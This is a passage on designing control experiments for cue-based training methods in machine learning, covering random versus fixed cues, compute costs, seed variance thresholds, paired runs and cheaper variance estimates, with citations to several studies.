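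Fixed and variable random cues can also give different results. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives each training image a random label, measures memorisation by how well the network can predict that label, and then penalises memorisation. The penalty improved test accuracy when the labels were fixed, but not when they were reshuffled in every pass. If a cue method helps with fixed random cues but not with variable ones, its benefit may likewise depend on having the same target in every pass, even if that target is meaningless.

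### The cost, and cheaper designs

Ying and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics card to train UpDn, and about six hours on a faster card for LXMERT. Three conditions with 20 runs each would therefore take about 60 hours for UpDn and 360 for LXMERT, before any tuning. Careful tuning can take far longer. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 hours of computing. It limited the computing time by tuning each method on shorter runs and keeping the settings for longer ones. A cue study could do the same if the controls get short tuning runs too.

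One control run can be enough to reject a strong claim. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that two single runs must differ by at least 2.77 standard deviations before the gap exceeds ordinary variation between seeds. In the worked example, that threshold is 1.1 points. If a single run with shuffled cues scored 62.6, against 60.0 for the baseline, it would therefore show that much of the gain doesn't need the right cues. It couldn't measure a content effect of 0.4 points, because that is below the threshold.

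Three runs per condition are a common compromise, but they limit which tests make sense. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that an exact rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, can't give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs each, even if every run in one condition scores higher than every run in the other.

Pairing the runs may reduce the number needed. The two runs in a pair share the same starting weights and data order, but one uses real cues and the other uses control cues, and the researchers analyse the differences within pairs. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. Knopov and Shvai found a correlation of 0.48 in one comparison of language models, but −0.23 and −0.44 in two comparisons of image classifiers, where pairing would have required more runs.

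Varying more than the seed also helps. Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole search for settings in every run. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied a less compute-intensive option, which is to search once and then vary as many other random choices as possible between runs, such as the data split, starting weights and data order. Varying more of these choices brought the estimate closer to the ideal one, using 1/51 of the compute.

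For a method with several cue losses, researchers can start by randomising only the one they think matters most. If the gain disappears, as it did when Ying and colleagues randomised the sufficiency objective, the method depends on that loss having correct cues. If the gain survives, they still need a fully random control, because the other losses may supply the same information.
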